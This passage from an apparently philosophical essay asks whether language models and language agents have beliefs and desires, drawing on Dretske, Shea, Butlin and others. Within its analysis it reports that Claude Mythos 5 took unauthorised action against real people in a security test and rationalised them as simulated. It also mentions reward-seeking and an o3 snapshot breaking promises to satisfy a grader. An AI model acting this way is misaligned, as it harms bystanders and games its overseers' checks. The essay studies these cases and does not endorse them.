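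Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help test the prediction about variety, which *Physics of RL* presents only as a hypothesis. If it is correct, rewards can give a state a role as well as link it to one movement. Training on varied puzzles apparently gave a state such a role in the Sokoban network.

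Under this prediction, things other than a desire for reward can also become general. Arithmetic works in many environments, as a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out. So does trying to do what the user intends, as long as the grader rewards it. Training on a variety of tasks favours a reward-seeking model over a well-intentioned one only if some tasks reward something the user did not intend, or if thinking about the grader improves results in some other way.

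A habit can also spread without contributing anything. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with an equation from evolutionary biology, named after George Price. In its simplest form, it is

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / mean of w

For each attempt, z is 1 if the trait is present and 0 if it isn't, and w measures how strongly training favours the attempt. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 attempts mention the grader, and 60 per cent of these succeed, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If the model learns only from its successes, it learns from 12 attempts that mention the grader and 32 that don't. The share that mention the grader rises from 20 per cent to 12/44, or about 27 per cent. The equation gives the same increase, 0.032 / 0.44 = 0.073. The result is the same whether or not mentioning the grader helped the attempts succeed. *Trait Hitchhiking in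 LLM Post-Training* confirms in a small simulation that a trait can spread because it accompanies good actions, even when the reward doesn't depend on the trait.

In Dretske's theory, recruitment requires more than a correlation with reward. The light-detecting state came to control the rat's paw because of what it indicated. A remark about the grader that only accompanies success doesn't control the model's behavior, even if training makes the remark common. Counting how often a model mentions its grader therefore can't show what the model is trying to do. Højmark and colleagues' method is better in this respect because it changes the model's belief and checks whether the action changes too.

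### Knowing that an action would cause harm

Other evidence suggests that what a model can state does not always restrain what it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that during a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that in simulated repetitions of the test, the model often acted this way even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

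One interpretation is that the model could use the fact to answer a question but not to choose an action, like the rats that knew the sugar was bad but kept pressing the lever for it. Another is that the fact did affect the choice, but the model's other goal outweighed it. People sometimes carry on when they know they are hurting someone, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model frequently reasoned that the people were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. This doesn't fit neatly with either interpretation. A belief that changes to suit the action is a poor guide to the world, though human beliefs also change in this way.

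Telling the interpretations apart would require strengthening the model's goal of avoiding harm without changing its knowledge. If the knowledge is isolated from that goal, the model's actions should stay much the same. If the two can combine, the model should do less harm.

### Agents with their goals in a text file

Philosophers have often discussed a different kind of system, the language agent, in which a program gives a language model a memory and a way of acting. A well-known example is the simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program stored a written description and a growing list of observations for each of the town's 25 inhabitants. It retrieved the entries that seemed most relevant, and a language model used them to draw conclusions, plan the character's day and decide what to do next. One character started with the intention to hold a Valentine's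 Day party. The characters spread the invitation, and several came at the right time.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that agents of this kind have beliefs and desires on most of the leading theories. On one theory, a belief is a representation that plays the right causal role. The stored sentence "The party starts at five" represents when the party starts, and it leads the character to set off at half past four if another sentence gives it the goal of attending. On a second theory, beliefs are dispositions, and the character is disposed to do much of what a person with that belief would do. On a third, something has beliefs if we can best make sense of its behaviour by attributing them. A good way to predict where the characters will be at five o'clock is to ask what each of them knows and wants.

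The design also makes the fourth requirement unusually easy to meet, because changing the character's goal takes one edit, while Højmark and colleagues needed a new round of training for each goal. A programmer can replace "wants to attend the party" with "wants to avoid the host" and leave every observation unchanged. The sentence about five o'clock will then help the character stay away.

A critic might object that a file has no beliefs, just as a diary has none, because its sentences do nothing until a language model reads them. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a possible answer in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with memory loss who writes down whatever he needs to know. They argued that the address of a museum in his notebook can be one of his beliefs, because he relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory. If they are right, a sentence can be stored in a file and still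 be a belief. But Otto understands what he reads and has many other beliefs to connect it with, and the argument leaves open whether the same is true of the language model that reads the file. The model may also act on a goal only partly. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, had instructions to reach a square and still went to fetch a useless key.

### Whether a goal has to fit with other goals

Butlin accepts that many of these systems are agents, but his standard for desire requires that an agent's desires tend to become coherent. Goals written in a text file have no such tendency. "Save money for the holiday" can be on one line and "buy everyone dinner tonight" on another, and both will stay there until something removes one. Elena's desires conflicted in a similar way when her car broke down, but she noticed this, compared them and gave something up.

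A language model that reads both lines may also notice the conflict. By Butlin's standard, the agent has desires only if the model regularly settles conflicts in the file and the results affect what the agent wants later, not just what it does next.

Shea makes a related demand about representations in general, which is that a system must have mechanisms that keep them coherent. Suppose a character learns that the party has moved from five o'clock to six. A person would normally stop believing that it starts at five and change any plans that depended on that time. An agent that simply adds the new sentence to its list has two conflicting records, and its behaviour will depend on which one the program retrieves. The model that calculated with a false law of gravity but identified that law as a mistake in a text seems to have a similar problem.

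Shea reasonably requires some process that tends to remove contradictions once they come up. Requiring perfect coherence would be too strict, because people can hold contradictory beliefs for years, particularly if they never think about them together. Shea's requirement goes further than the third, because an agent could draw a correct conclusion from any two sentences in its memory without ever withdrawing anything. It would pass a test of inference but eventually believe nearly everything it had ever read.

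Coherence is also a matter of degree, so this argument doesn't apply equally to all language agents. A program could compare each new observation with an agent's old ones and mark any old ones that are out of date. If it did this reliably, Shea's demand would no longer be a reason to deny that the agent has beliefs.

### The argument that language models are not agents

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that language models are not agents. They derive three conditions for autonomous agency from theories of mind that emphasise the living body. An agent must produce and maintain itself through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. They describe a language model as a library that talks, and argue that it fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

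Dretske's rat will eventually die if it finds no food, so getting food matters to the rat itself, whatever an experimenter wants. A language model, by contrast, continues to exist whether it answers well or badly, and its answers do not normally repair or damage it. Barandiaran and Almendros can therefore accept that a model's behaviour has the structure of purposeful action and still deny that the purpose belongs to the model.

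Their first condition seems too strong as a test for beliefs and desires, even if it correctly describes living things. A person kept alive entirely by other people and machines could still believe that it was raining and want the window closed. Her beliefs and desires could guide her choices even though her own activity did not keep her alive.

The second condition is harder to assess. A model's goals do seem to come from outside, since developers choose what to reward and users write the instructions. But Nora's goal of avoiding tea came from her doctor, and it became hers when she accepted it in view of other things she cared about. The late snapshot of o3 may also have had a goal that nobody gave it on purpose. OpenAI chose the rewards, but it presumably did not intend the model to break promises in order to satisfy a grader. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that outside pressures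 still produced this goal, but evolution produced a rat's taste for sugar in much the same way.

### Dretske and a goal written in a prompt

Dretske's requirement that a state be a product of learning gives an odd result for language agents. Suppose a user writes "find the cheapest train to Lyon", and the model compares timetables and chooses a slow train over a faster, more expensive one. The instruction guides everything the model does. But the state that represents the cheapest train to Lyon may never have occurred before, and if it hasn't, no reward can have given it control of the model's behaviour. On a strict reading of the requirement, the goal belongs to the user, who has set the model much as one sets a thermostat.

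A defender of Dretske would probably say that this applies learning to the wrong thing. Training taught the model to follow instructions in general, and the user supplied only the particular instruction. The model also learned its states for trains, prices and places. The goal could then be a desire derived from a more basic one, perhaps for a high score, and the belief that finding a cheap train will get one.

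That may be true of a strongly reward-seeking model, but it is only one possibility. Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, a reward-seeking model may want a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model might also follow instructions without thinking about scores at all, and then its more basic desire would have to be to do what users ask. Training could have produced that desire, but Dretske's definition of a pure desire doesn't identify it. The definition picks out only the outcomes that reinforce the model's behaviour, and during training that outcome was the score.

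The defender also has to explain how a general ability to follow instructions turns a new sentence into a goal. Dretske faced the same difficulty with Elena, because her derived desires depended on an ability to reason from ends to means, and recruitment did not explain that ability. Training can at least produce such an ability, since nobody programmed the language model to search for trains. But the training has to shape how the model uses whatever goal it receives, which is different from strengthening one indicator's control over one movement.

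If the user changes the instruction to "find the fastest train", the model can use the same timetable to make a different choice without new training. The goal in the prompt therefore meets the fourth requirement better than the goal in the Sokoban network's weights. On the strict reading of Dretske, however, the Sokoban network's goal better qualifies as a desire because it has a longer history of reward.
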